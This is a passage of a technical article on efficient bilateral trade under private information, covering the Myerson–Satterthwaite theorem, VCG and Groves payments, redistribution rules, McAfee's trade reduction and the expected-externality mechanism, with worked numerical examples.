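# Efficient trade under private information: mechanisms that escape the Myerson–Satterthwaite impossibility, and whether AI agents could use them

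## The impossibility theorem and the conditions it rests on

In bilateral trade, one seller owns one indivisible good, one buyer may want it, and neither has anyone else to deal with. If the buyer values the good more than the seller does, a sale at any price between the two valuations leaves both better off. But each usually knows only its own valuation. A buyer who would pay 90 has a reason to act as though the limit were 60, and the seller has a reason to overstate its own valuation, so they sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited both. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 theorem shows that, under fairly ordinary conditions, no bargaining procedure can rule out such failures unless an outsider contributes money.

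The theorem belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics that treats the rules of an exchange as something people can choose. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), traces the field back to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that economic institutions serve to communicate knowledge scattered among many people. In 1972 Leonid Hurwicz asked what would induce those people to share it honestly.

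Economists have since found several ways around the theorem, each of which changes one of its conditions: when the parties commit themselves, who owns the good at the start, whether the parties will trade again, whether their information is correlated, or whether they can prove what they know. The theorem also applies to AI agents that bargain for people or firms, and which of these methods the agents could use depends on what each method requires.

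### The setting and its terms

The buyer's value is *v*. The seller's cost, *c*, is what the good is worth to the seller if they keep it. In the standard example, *v* and *c* are independent and uniform on [0,1], meaning that each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that knowing one gives no information about the other.

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns the parties' reports into an allocation (who ends up with the good) and payments. Sealed-bid auctions and posted prices are both mechanisms. A party's *type* is what it privately knows, here *v* or *c*. The parties also share a *common prior*, a probability distribution over everyone's types, and know that they share it. So the seller does not know *v* but knows how likely each possible *v* is, and the buyer knows that the seller knows this.

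With *quasilinear utility*, a party's payoff is its value for the allocation plus its money. At a price *p*, the buyer gains *v* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *c*. Each party values an extra unit of money the same at any level of wealth. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume risk neutrality, so each party cares only about its expected payoff. *Ex post efficiency* means that the good always ends up with whoever values it most, so the parties trade whenever *v* exceeds *c* and do not trade when *c* exceeds *v*.

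Two definitions of honest reporting are in use. Under *dominant-strategy incentive compatibility*, telling the truth is best for each party whatever the others report. *Bayesian incentive compatibility* is weaker, requiring only that telling the truth be best for each party on average, given its beliefs and truthful reports by the others.

A small example in Myerson's lecture shows the difference. The good is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, each with probability one half. A mediator proposes to split the difference between the two reports whenever the buyer's report is higher. A seller with valuation 0 who reports honestly sells at 10 or 50, for an expected profit of 30. By claiming 80, the same seller sells only to the high-value buyer, but at 90, for an expected profit of 45. The mediator can remove this incentive to lie by changing the terms when exactly one party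 is reluctant (a seller at 80 or a buyer at 20). The sale then goes through with probability 5/6, at the reluctant party's valuation. The seller with valuation 0 now expects 33.33 from either report, which is just enough for Bayesian incentive compatibility. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility still fails, because if this seller knew that the buyer had reported 100, honesty would bring in 50 and lying an expected 66.67.

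Participation conditions also differ in timing. *Ex ante participation* means that each party expects to gain before it learns its type. *Interim participation* means that each party, already knowing its type, expects to do at least as well inside the mechanism as outside it. In Myerson's repaired plan, each trader expects to gain 16.67 before learning its type, but a seller who already knows that the good is worth 80 expects to gain nothing and is only just willing to join. A plan can appeal to every party before they learn their types and still lose some of them afterward. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes six concepts of efficiency by when one judges welfare and whether one takes incentives into account.

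Finally, *budget balance* means that payments among the parties sum to zero, either in every case (ex post) or on average (ex ante). Requiring balance only on average does not make efficient trade easier, at least in this setting. In *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved that the same trading rules are feasible whether payments must sum to zero in every case or the mechanism only has to avoid an expected deficit.

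### The revelation principle

The revelation principle, which several economists reached independently in the 1970s, makes it possible to prove a claim about every bargaining procedure without listing them all. It states that whatever outcome a procedure produces in equilibrium, a mechanism that simply collects truthful reports of types can produce as well. *Mechanism Design*, a chapter of a computer-science dissertation, explains the idea by adding a software interface to an arbitrary procedure. Each party tells the software its type, and the software plays the original game on that party's behalf, bluffing exactly as the party would have bluffed. Because the software already plays the party's best strategy for its true type, the party gains nothing by misreporting, and the outcome is the same as before. So if no truthful mechanism achieves efficient trade, no other procedure does either,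 including haggling, auctions and protocols not yet invented. The argument assumes that the parties work out their best strategies without error and that the operator keeps to the rule after seeing the reports. It also preserves only one equilibrium of the original procedure and leaves open whether the parties would have settled on that one.

### The theorem

William Vickrey showed that a mechanism cannot generally combine dominant-strategy truthfulness and efficiency without a subsidy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet later showed that a mechanism can do so if the truthfulness requirement is weakened to Bayesian incentive compatibility, but in their mechanism some parties who already know their types expect to lose by joining. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) then asked whether any mechanism could meet these weaker requirements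 without that expected loss.

Their answer, stated exactly, is this. Suppose that the seller's cost and the buyer's value are independent, that each has a continuous and strictly positive probability density over an interval, and that the interiors of the two intervals overlap. Suppose too that both parties are risk neutral with quasilinear utility. Then no mechanism satisfies all of the following:

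- Bayesian incentive compatibility
- interim participation
- budget balance without an outside subsidy
- ex post efficiency

The problem is hard because the ranges of possible costs and values overlap. Suppose the seller's cost lies between 0 and 0.4 and the buyer's value between 0.6 and 1. Trade is then always worthwhile, and a fixed price of 0.5 works. Neither party's report affects the outcome, so neither has a reason to lie, both always gain, and the buyer's payment goes straight to the seller. If instead every possible cost exceeds every possible value, it is efficient never to trade. A fixed price fails when the ranges overlap because it cannot separate worthwhile sales from worthless ones. With cost and value both uniform on [0,1], a price of 0.5 blocks a sale between a buyer at 0.9 and a seller at 0.6, because the seller refuses, and one between a buyer at 0.4 and a seller at 0.1,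 because the buyer refuses.

The assumption of a positive density also matters, because without it efficient trade is sometimes possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3. The ranges overlap, yet a fixed price of 2 is efficient, because both sides accept it exactly when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, the only case in which trade produces a gain. But efficient trade can be impossible even when types take only a few values. In *Withholding and damage in Bayesian trade mechanisms*, Manea and Maskin (2023) show this for a seller whose cost is either 3 or some number below 1 and a buyer whose value is 1 or 4, all equally likely. If the seller's low cost is 0.5, the best mechanism completes the sale between the low-cost seller and the low-value buyer only 80% of the time.

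### Why the money runs out

The reason for the impossibility is easiest to see in the uniform example. If a mechanism achieved efficient trade, a buyer with value *v* would get the good whenever *c* is below *v*, which happens with probability *v*. A second buyer with a slightly higher value could copy the first one's report, trade just as often for the same payment, and gain the extra value in each trade. To keep the second buyer honest, the mechanism must leave it better off than the first by at least this expected gain. Adding up these increments from 0 to *v* gives a payoff of at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning for the seller, working down from a cost of 1, gives another 1/6 on average.

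These payoffs are *information rents*, the amounts a mechanism must give the buyer and seller because they could pretend to have a different value or cost. Together they come to 1/3. Value exceeds cost half the time, and the average gap is then 1/3, so the gains from trade average only 1/6. An outside party must supply the remaining 1/6, which Myerson and Satterthwaite prove is the smallest subsidy that works.

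For other distributions, the shortfall is the integral of *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) from the buyer's lowest value to the seller's highest cost, where *F*(*t*) is the probability that the cost is below *t* and 1 − *G*(*t*) is the probability that the value is above *t*. The integral is positive whenever the ranges overlap as the theorem assumes. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, likewise explains that under efficient trade the rents together exceed the total gains from trade.

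### The best that voluntary trade can do

Which worthwhile trades to give up depends on the rents each trade creates. When a buyer with value *v* trades more often, every buyer with a higher value can profit more by imitating that report, so the mechanism has to leave all of them a larger rent. The same applies to sellers with lower costs. If values and costs are uniform on [0, 1], subtracting these rents from the gains of the trade that causes them lowers the buyer's value from *v* to 2*v* − 1 and raises the seller's cost from *c* to 2*c*. The mechanism can run without a subsidy only if the difference, 2(*v* − *c*) − 1, averages at least zero across the pairs who trade, which means the average gap between value and cost must be at least 1/2. Under efficient trade, the average gap is only 1/3.

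Dropping the trades with the smallest gaps raises the average gap with the least loss of gains. If a sale takes place only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least *d*, the average gap among completed sales is *d* + (1 − *d*)/3, which reaches 1/2 at *d* = 1/4. So the best voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism trades only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's cost. This happens with probability 9/32, so with an average gap of 1/2 the expected gains are 9/64, about 84% of the first-best 1/6. Nearly 44% of worthwhile sales, those with the smallest gains, do not happen.

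An ordinary procedure reaches this limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a game in which buyer and seller submit sealed offers. In one version, they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask, at a price halfway between the two. With uniform types, there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, at least over the range where trade is possible. They therefore trade exactly when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. A buyer with *v* = 0.6 bids about 0.48 and a seller with *c* = 0.5 asks about 0.58, so they do not trade.

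Both are acting rationally. Suppose the buyer at 0.6 lowers their bid from 0.6 to 0.58. The price falls by 0.01 in every sale that still goes through. The buyer loses only the sales in which the ask was between 0.58 and 0.6, and those would have earned almost no profit because the price would have been so close to 0.6. A little shading therefore always raises the buyer's expected profit, and more shading keeps raising it until the profit from the additional lost sales offsets the gain from a better price. By the same reasoning, the seller asks for more than their cost, so pairs with only a small gap between value and cost fail to trade.

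However, sealed offers do not guarantee 84%. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, cites work by Leininger, Linhart and Radner showing that this game has infinitely many other equilibria, with results ranging from the second best down to no gains at all. A fixed price of 0.5 is more dependable, securing gains of 1/8, or 75% of the maximum, without either party having to calculate anything. McAfee proved more generally that when the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost, any fixed price between the two captures at least half the possible gains.

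The best mechanism realises 84% of the first-best gains in the uniform example, but it can do worse with other distributions. Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that the best voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism realises at least 50% of those gains for any independent distributions with finite expected gains. Some distributions bring it arbitrarily close to 50%, so the bound cannot be improved. Earlier bounds had placed the worst case between about 32% and 74%.

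### Which conditions can change

Several natural ideas fail because they leave the theorem's conditions in place. Manea and Maskin show that, when types take finitely many values, letting the mechanism's operator burn money or withhold the good from both parties never raises total welfare. Damaging the good in the seller's hands sometimes does, provided that it hurts some lower-valuation seller more than the highest-valuation one. Longer bargaining doesn't help either. McAfee notes that parties who can make offers over time may eventually complete every worthwhile sale, but the delay loses them as much value as the missed sales did.

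Changing who owns the good can make a real difference. In Myerson's example with valuations of 0 or 80 and 20 or 100, efficient trade is impossible when the first person owns the good. Give it to the second person instead, and a price of 50, which either may refuse, always puts it in the right hands. Adding traders helps too. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a truthful, balanced mechanism for many buyers and sellers that sacrifices at most the single least valuable trade, as well as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, which keep every worthwhile trade but run a deficit. Even the assumption about money is open to change, since Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that enough risk aversion can make efficient trade possible. Most of the theorem's conditions have some such counterpart:

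| Condition of the theorem | Mechanism or arrangement that changes it |
|---|---|
| Each party knows its type before it decides whether to join | Expected-externality mechanism, which the parties accept before their private information arrives |
| One party owns the whole good | Shared ownership, with a rule for buying out the other owner |
| The parties trade once | Repeated trade, with future dealings at stake in today's report |
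| Types are independent | Side bets, meaning extra payments that depend on the other party's report |
| Nobody can prove a type | Verified disclosure |
| No outsider adds money | Groves mechanism with a subsidy |
| Utility is quasilinear | Trade between parties with risk aversion or wealth effects |
| There is one buyer and one seller | Double auction among many traders, at the cost of at most one sale |
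| The ranges of value and cost overlap | Fixed price, where the ranges lie apart |

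## Groves payments and the deficit they leave

A sponsor who adds money can make trade efficient even between one buyer and one seller. The payments follow a family of rules that Theodore Groves described in 1973. Calculating how much money these payments require also shows when the parties can trade efficiently without a sponsor.

### How the payments work

In a *Groves mechanism*, each party reports how much it values every possible outcome, and the mechanism carries out the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then pays each party the total value the others reported for that outcome, minus an amount that the party's own report cannot change.

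These payments make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Each party ends up with its true value for the outcome plus the others' reported value, less the fixed amount, so it wants the outcome that maximises the sum of the first two. The mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises the party's *reported* value plus the others' reported value. If the party reports truthfully, the two sums are the same, so it cannot gain by lying, whatever the others report. It therefore needs no beliefs about their types.

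If the fixed amount is zero, every party's payoff equals the total value of the whole group. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) notes that this would take a very large outside budget. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism reduces the cost by setting the fixed amount at the value the others could have achieved without the party. Each party then pays for the loss it causes the others. In an auction of one good, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, because the runner-up would otherwise have received the good. The losers pay nothing because their presence causes the others no loss.

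Only Groves mechanisms are both efficient and dominant-strategy truthful. Cavallo credits the proof to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont in 1977 for unrestricted valuations, and to Bengt Holmström in 1979 for any set of valuations that contains a smooth path between any two of its members.

Krishna and Perry work out the payments for bilateral trade in *Efficient Mechanism Design* (1998). When a sale takes place, the buyer pays the seller's reported cost *c* and the seller receives the buyer's reported value *v*. Each party's report affects whether they trade but never the price that party faces. The buyer at 0.6 and the seller at 0.5, who fail to trade when they submit sealed offers, do trade under these payments. The buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.6, and each is 0.1 better off. The operator loses 0.1, which is the whole gain from the trade. The deficit on every sale is *v* − *c*,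 and in the uniform example it averages 1/6 across all pairs, including those that don't trade.

### The budget test

In the 1990s, economists found an inequality that settles whether any other mechanism could avoid the deficit. It applies to any number of parties and any status quo. Let *S* be the greatest total value that the parties can achieve, given their types, and let *o*ᵢ be what party *i* gets if it stays out. With *n* parties, an efficient, truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism exists if and only if

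Σᵢ min { E[*S* | type of *i*] − *o*ᵢ } ≥ (*n* − 1) E[*S*],

where each minimum runs over all of party *i*'s possible types.

The information rents that keep each type from imitating its neighbours depend only on the allocation rule, so two truthful mechanisms with the same rule can differ in a party's expected payoff only by an amount that is the same for all of that party's types. In a Groves mechanism, a party expects E[*S* | type] less a fixed charge *k*ᵢ. Every other efficient and truthful mechanism must then give it the same expected payoff for some value of *k*ᵢ. Williams (1999), in *A characterization of efficient, bayesian incentive compatible mechanisms*, proved this equivalence for mechanisms that are only Bayesian incentive compatible, so requiring only this weaker form of truthfulness saves no money on average.

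Voluntary participation limits the charges. Party *i* joins only if E[*S* | type] − *k*ᵢ is at least *o*ᵢ, and this must hold for each of its possible types. The highest charge that meets this condition is the minimum of E[*S* | type] − *o*ᵢ over those types. The minimum occurs at the *worst-off type*, the one that gains least from taking part.

The parties' expected payoffs add up to *n*E[*S*] minus the sum of the charges. Without outside money, this total cannot exceed E[*S*], the value they create. So the charges must total at least (*n* − 1)E[*S*], and the parties will accept charges that high only if the inequality holds.

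When it does hold, a Groves mechanism with the highest acceptable charges covers its costs on average, though not necessarily every time. Krishna and Perry show how to make payments balance exactly every time. They start from the expected-externality mechanism, which already balances because it bases payments on average beliefs, and add fixed transfers among the parties. With these transfers, all but one of the parties have the same expected payoff as under the Groves mechanism, and the remaining party's is at least as high.

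*Bayesian and Weakly Robust First Best Mechanisms* (Makowski and Mezzetti, 1994) states the condition for efficiency in terms of gains from trade. Giving every party the total gains creates a deficit, and efficiency is possible if and only if charges that do not distort anyone's behaviour can cover the deficit.

In the uniform example, *S* is the larger of *v* and *c*, which averages 2/3. A buyer with value *v* expects *S* to be (1 + *v*²)/2 and gives up nothing by joining, so the buyer's minimum is 1/2, at *v* = 0. A seller with cost *c* expects *S* to be (1 + *c*²)/2 but already owns a good worth *c*. Subtracting *c* leaves (1 − *c*)²/2, so the seller's minimum is 0, at *c* = 1. The two minima add up to 1/2, but the test requires 2/3, so the example falls short by 1/6.

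*Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* (Skrzypacz and Toikka, 2015) gives a quicker way to calculate this deficit. It is the expected gains from trade minus the sum of the gains that the most pessimistic buyer and the most pessimistic seller each expect. A buyer who values the good at 0 and a seller who values it at 1 both expect zero gains, so the deficit is the full average gain of 1/6.

*Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining* (Segal and Whinston 2013) makes explicit that the "only if" half of the test needs types that form a connected range. In the earlier example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3. If all four are equally likely, the expected gain from trade is 1/2 and the worst-off types expect none of it, so the inequality fails by 1/2. Yet a fixed price of 2 is efficient. Because no buyer has a value between 0 and 3, the buyer at 3 cannot pass for one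 with a slightly lower value. A mechanism can therefore leave that buyer a gain of 1 from the trade, where the Groves payments would leave 2.

The result of the test also depends heavily on the status quo. Suppose that two people have the valuations of the uniform example but neither owns the good, so that each gets nothing by staying out. Both minima are now 1/2, and their sum of 1 exceeds the required 2/3 by 1/3. This surplus equals the average revenue of the VCG mechanism, which in this case is an auction where the higher bidder pays the lower bid. Krishna and Perry prove that efficiency and a balanced budget are always compatible when nobody values any outcome negatively and staying out is worth nothing to anyone.

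VCG payments may not cover the cost of a project. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and two neighbours value it at 80 and 70. Each pays only the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover, so the first pays 30 and the second pays 20, which leaves half the cost unpaid. Krishna and Perry use the test to show that no efficient, voluntary mechanism can always cover the cost of such a project if it is sometimes worth building and a neighbour might not value it at all.

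### Returning a surplus

The VCG mechanism collects payments even when the good has no seller to receive them. Cavallo's examples include housemates deciding who gets a jointly owned car on a Friday night and astronomers competing for time on a public telescope. Unless the group can get the payment back, it allocates the good efficiently but loses the money the winner pays.

Dividing the payment equally among the bidders would give them a reason to misreport their values. Suppose four bidders value a good at 10, 8, 6 and 4. The winner pays 8, and equal shares would return 2 to each bidder. The runner-up could bid 9.6, still lose, and collect 2.4. A rebate keeps honest reporting a dominant strategy only if the recipient's own report cannot affect it. Such a rebate reduces the fixed amount in the recipient's Groves payment.

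Martin Bailey proposed rebates of this kind in 1997. Cavallo's version gives each party 1/*n* of the smallest revenue that the VCG mechanism could have collected given the other parties' reports. For a single good, this is 1/*n* of the second-highest bid among the others:

| Bidder's value | Second-highest bid among the others | Rebate | Final payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
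| 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The rebates add up to 7, so 1 of the original 8 is left over. In general, the leftover is 2/*n* times the gap between the second- and third-highest bids, and it shrinks towards zero as more bidders take part. According to *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012), Cavallo's rule coincides with Bailey's in settings where an extra bidder never lowers revenue, and Porter, Shoham and Tennenholtz found the single-good version independently. The rule suits a fixed group better than an open one, because an open invitation would attract people who want only the rebate. The bidder at 4, for example, collects 2 without coming close to winning.

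Cavallo's rule does worst when the third-highest bid is zero, because the top two bidders then get nothing back. With *n* bidders, it then leaves 2/*n* of the revenue undistributed. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the rule that leaves the smallest share of the revenue in the worst case. They made each rebate a weighted sum of the other bids, ranked by size, and found the best weights by linear programming. For one good, their rule never leaves more than (*n* − 1)/(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) of the revenue. According to a lecture of the same title (Guo 2009), Cavallo's rule can leave 40% with five bidders and the optimal rule 27%. With ten bidders, they can leave 20% and 1.8%. The lecture also reports that no deterministic, anonymous, efficient and truthful rule that avoids a deficit has a better worst case. Hervé Moulin independently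 found the same rule while measuring the waste against the value of the goods instead of the revenue.

A rule with a better guarantee can still return less money in a particular case. For four bidders, the optimal rule pays each one 2/7 of the second-highest bid among the others, minus 1/7 of the third-highest. With bids of 10, 8, 6 and 4, it returns about 5.4 in total, while Cavallo's rule returns 7.

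No Groves mechanism for these auctions returns all the payments to the bidders every time, but a group can balance its budget exactly by giving up a little efficiency. Cavallo describes a 2004 proposal by Boi Faltings that leaves some parties out of the decision and gives them the money. If the four bidders exclude one at random, the other three hold an auction and the excluded bidder collects the proceeds. The good goes to the wrong person only when the excluded bidder is the one who values it at 10. This happens a quarter of the time and loses 2 in value, so the average loss is 0.5, which is less than the 1 that Cavallo's rule leaves undistributed.

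Decisions about shared projects have been harder to handle than auctions. In *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, Guo (2026) considers a group that already has the money for a project and keeps the money if it decides not to build. VCG payments produce a surplus in this setting. For arbitrary valuations, the best earlier rule guaranteed a share of the best possible total payoff that fell towards 1/2 as the group grew, whereas the share Guo guarantees approaches 100%.

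The ideal rebate is difficult to implement because it depends on how far the reported total falls short of the project's cost, and this total includes the recipient's own report. Guo's mechanism estimates the shortfall by averaging over the other parties' reports in place of the recipient's. It then estimates the error of that estimate by the same method, then the remaining error, and so on. The guarantee improves extremely slowly with the number of people, *n*, because the lost share shrinks in proportion to 1/log log *n*, and log log *n* is still below 3 for a million people. Guo also leaves out the participation condition, so some people may lose by taking part.

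*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) achieves exact balance by assuming that the parties are unusually cautious. The mechanism leaves them unsure which of several payment rules will apply, and each party judges it by its own worst case. Each party then behaves as if it would pay its full VCG amount, even though the actual payments sum to zero. A party that instead counted on an average refund might have a reason to misreport.

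Language models can also search for rebate rules. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had a model write candidate rules as short programs. They scored the candidates on simulated bids and used the best as starting points for new ones. Fixed code lowered any rebates that would have caused a deficit. The system rediscovered a known redistribution rule. In their test case, with four bidders and two identical goods, that rule returns an average of 0.5 out of average revenue of 0.8.

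### Paying for a deficit

All of these rules return money that the mechanism has already collected. In bilateral trade there is none to return, so the operator would instead have to charge each party an amount that does not depend on that party's report.

Suppose the operator in the uniform example charges the buyer and the seller 1/12 each to take part, to cover the 1/6 deficit. Before learning their types, both would accept, since each expects to gain 1/6 from the Groves payments. But a buyer who already knows *v* expects to gain only *v*²/2, which is less than 1/12 whenever *v* is below about 0.41. Those buyers stay away, and so do sellers with costs above about 0.59. A buyer with value 0.4 and a seller with cost 0.1 then miss a worthwhile trade. Lowering the charge doesn't solve the problem, because the worst-off types expect to gain nothing and would refuse to pay anything.

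The remaining option is for a sponsor to cover the deficit. Segal and Whinston show that when each of two parties has a type for which the status quo is always efficient, such as a buyer who values the good at 0 and a seller who values it at 1, the expected subsidy equals the expected gains from trade. The sponsor can therefore reduce the subsidy by initially giving the good to the party likely to value it more, where that is possible.

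The subsidy adds little efficiency. In the uniform example, the best unsubsidised mechanism already achieves gains of 9/64, or about 0.141, and the sponsor spends 0.167 on average to raise them by only 0.026. The subsidy is otherwise a transfer to the buyer and seller. If the sponsor can raise money at no cost to anyone else, the extra trades still make the subsidy worthwhile. But if raising each unit destroys more than about 0.16 units of value elsewhere, as a tax might, the unsubsidised mechanism is better overall. The sponsor also has to prevent the parties from misreporting jointly. If they agree to report *v* = 1 and *c* = 0, they collect 1 from the sponsor between them, whatever the good is worth.

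### Markets with many traders

The deficit matters much less when more people trade. Suppose *N* buyers each want one unit of a good and *N* sellers each own one, with all valuations independent and uniform on [0,1]. Efficiency requires the units to go to the *N* people who value them most. Under VCG payments, each buyer who trades pays the highest valuation among the people left without a unit, and each seller who trades receives the lowest valuation among the people who end up with one. So on every trade the operator loses the difference between the *N*th and (*N*+1)th highest valuations.

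This gap averages 1/(2*N* + 1), and an average of *N*/2 trades take place, so the expected deficit is *N*/(4*N* + 2). With one buyer and one seller it is 1/6, as before, and it stays below 1/4 however many traders join. The deficit is 1/*N* of the total gains from trade, which keep growing with the market.

Preston McAfee's *trade reduction* mechanism, published in 1992, needs no subsidy. It ranks buyers from the highest value down and sellers from the lowest cost up, then matches them in order while the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. It sets a trial price halfway between the buyer's value and the seller's cost in the next pair, which should not trade. If every matched trader would accept that price, they all trade at it. Otherwise, the mechanism drops the last matched pair. The remaining buyers then each pay the dropped buyer's value, and the remaining sellers each receive the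 dropped seller's cost.

For example, suppose the buyers' values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.45 and the sellers' costs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7. The first two buyers and sellers match. The third pair sets a trial price of 0.575, which all four matched traders accept, so the outcome is efficient and the budget balances. If the third buyer's value is 0.2 instead, the trial price falls to 0.45, and the seller with a cost of 0.5 would lose by accepting it. The mechanism drops that seller and the buyer with a value of 0.6. The remaining buyer then pays 0.6, the remaining seller receives 0.5, and the operator keeps 0.1. The lost trade was worth 0.1 out of total possible gains of 0.9. VCG payments would have completed both trades and cost the operator 0.2.

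Honesty is a dominant strategy because people who do not trade always set the prices. Trade reduction therefore cannot help a single buyer and seller, because with no next pair to set a price, the mechanism drops their only trade.

The table shows how both costs shrink in the uniform example. The last column assumes that the mechanism always drops the least valuable trade, so McAfee's rule, which sometimes keeps it, can only do better.

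| Buyers and sellers on each side | Total gains from trade | VCG deficit | Deficit as a share of gains | Share of gains lost by dropping one trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 2.38 | 0.24 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 24.9 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.06% |

As the market grows, dropping the least valuable trade loses a smaller share of the gains from trade, for two reasons. There are more trades, so each is a smaller part of the total, and the valuations lie closer together, so the least valuable trade is worth less. The lost share therefore falls roughly in proportion to one over the square of the number of traders.

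Ordinary sealed offers improve at a similar rate. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved in 1994 that in a double auction with a single price, traders' offers differ from their true valuations by an amount at most proportional to 1/*N*, and the share of the gains from trade they lose is at most proportional to 1/*N*². A trader in a large market is unlikely to move the price, so shading an offer brings little gain and risks losing a profitable trade.

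## The expected-externality mechanism

Under Groves payments, the seller receives the buyer's reported value, while the buyer pays only the seller's reported cost. If the buyer had to fund the difference, the buyer would understate that value. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, and separately Kenneth Arrow, published a mechanism that balances the budget, also called the AGV mechanism after its three inventors. It pays each party the average effect of its report on the others, calculated from the common prior. This average does not depend on anyone else's report, so the others can fund it without any change in their incentives. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, quote Arrow's description of an approach that "achieves efficiency and avoids the waste of resources in the incentive payments".

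### The formula and the proof

Suppose that *n* parties report their types and the mechanism carries out the outcome with the highest total reported value. Let *g*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) be the total value that the other parties get from this outcome, on average, when party *i* reports *a*ᵢ and everyone else is truthful. This is party *i*'s *expected externality*. Party *i* receives

*t*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) − [1/(*n* − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ *g*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ),

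which is its own expected externality less an equal share of everyone else's.

The payments sum to zero whatever the parties report, because party *j* receives *g*ⱼ once and the other *n* − 1 parties each pay 1/(*n* − 1) of it. The proof that truth is an equilibrium has three steps:

1. Party *i*'s report has no effect on its share of the others' payments, so that share cannot influence what it reports.
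2. What remains is the party's own value from the outcome plus *g*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ). If the others are truthful, this is, on average, the total value of the outcome to the whole group.
3. If party *i* is truthful too, the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest true total for every combination of types. No other report can raise the total in any single case, so none can raise the average.

Step 2 relies on the parties' types being independent. The operator calculates *g*ᵢ from the beliefs that go with the type party *i* reports, while party *i* calculates its expected payoff from the beliefs that go with its true type. When types are independent, these beliefs are the same. But if buyers with high values expect sellers to have high costs, a buyer who reports a false value receives a payment based on beliefs the buyer does not hold, and step 2 fails.

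When types take finitely many values, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also prove that an efficient, truthful and balanced mechanism exists under a weaker condition on beliefs. In effect, the condition rules out any change in the pattern of reports that every party could have caused by lying on its own. With a balanced budget, a fine on one party must go to another, so fines can deter lying only if at least one party could not have caused the change and can receive the money. Independent types meet this condition, and so do some correlated ones. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet left open whether the condition is necessary.

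### The uniform example

When the buyer reports *v*, the seller gives up the good with probability *v*, at an average cost of *v*/2 when trade occurs, so the report costs the seller *v*²/2 on average. When the seller reports *c*, the buyer gets the good with probability 1 − *c* and values it at (1 + *c*)/2 on average when trade occurs, so the report is worth (1 − *c*²)/2 to the buyer on average. The buyer pays the seller the sum, *v*²/2 + (1 − *c*²)/2, whether or not the good changes hands.

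A buyer with value *v* who reports *r* gets the good with probability *r* and pays *r*²/2, plus an amount that does not depend on *r*. Leaving that amount aside, the buyer's expected gain is *vr* − *r*²/2, which is highest at *r* = *v*, so the buyer does best by reporting honestly.

These payments favour the seller. A fixed transfer of 1/4 from the seller to the buyer makes the two sides symmetric and does not change their incentives, because neither report affects it. The net payment from buyer to seller becomes 1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2.

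The buyer with a value of 0.6 and the seller with a cost of 0.5 now trade. The buyer pays 0.305, so the buyer gains 0.295 and the seller loses 0.195. If the seller's cost is 0.7 instead, there is no sale, but the buyer still pays 0.185. The payments give each party the right incentive on average, but they can leave either side much worse off in a particular case.

*On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, a companion paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, gives a two-party rule that reduces these swings by balancing the budget differently. The rule first splits the total value equally. It then compares the totals that each party would expect knowing only its own type, and the party with the higher expectation receives half the difference from the other. Applied to the gains from trade in the uniform example, this rule sets a price of 0.5225 when *v* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, so the buyer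 gains 0.0775 and the seller 0.0225.

Their numerical example shows the same contrast. In one case the efficient outcome is worth 30 to one person and 10 to the other. Under the standard rule, the first person pays 43 and ends up with −13. The alternative rule leaves the first person with 1.5 and the second with 38.5. Each type's expected payoff is the same under both rules, up to a fixed transfer, so the alternative doesn't help a party that expects to lose.

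### Who expects to lose

With the fixed transfer of 1/4, a buyer with value *v* expects *v*²/2 − 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* expects (1 − *c*)²/2 − 1/12. Each side gains 1/12 on average, so both would agree to take part before learning their types. Once they know their types, buyers with values below about 0.41 and sellers with costs above about 0.59 expect a loss and would rather stay out. Roughly 65% of pairs include at least one such trader. Groves payments with a charge of 1/12 on each side give the same expected payoffs, so the same types would stay out.

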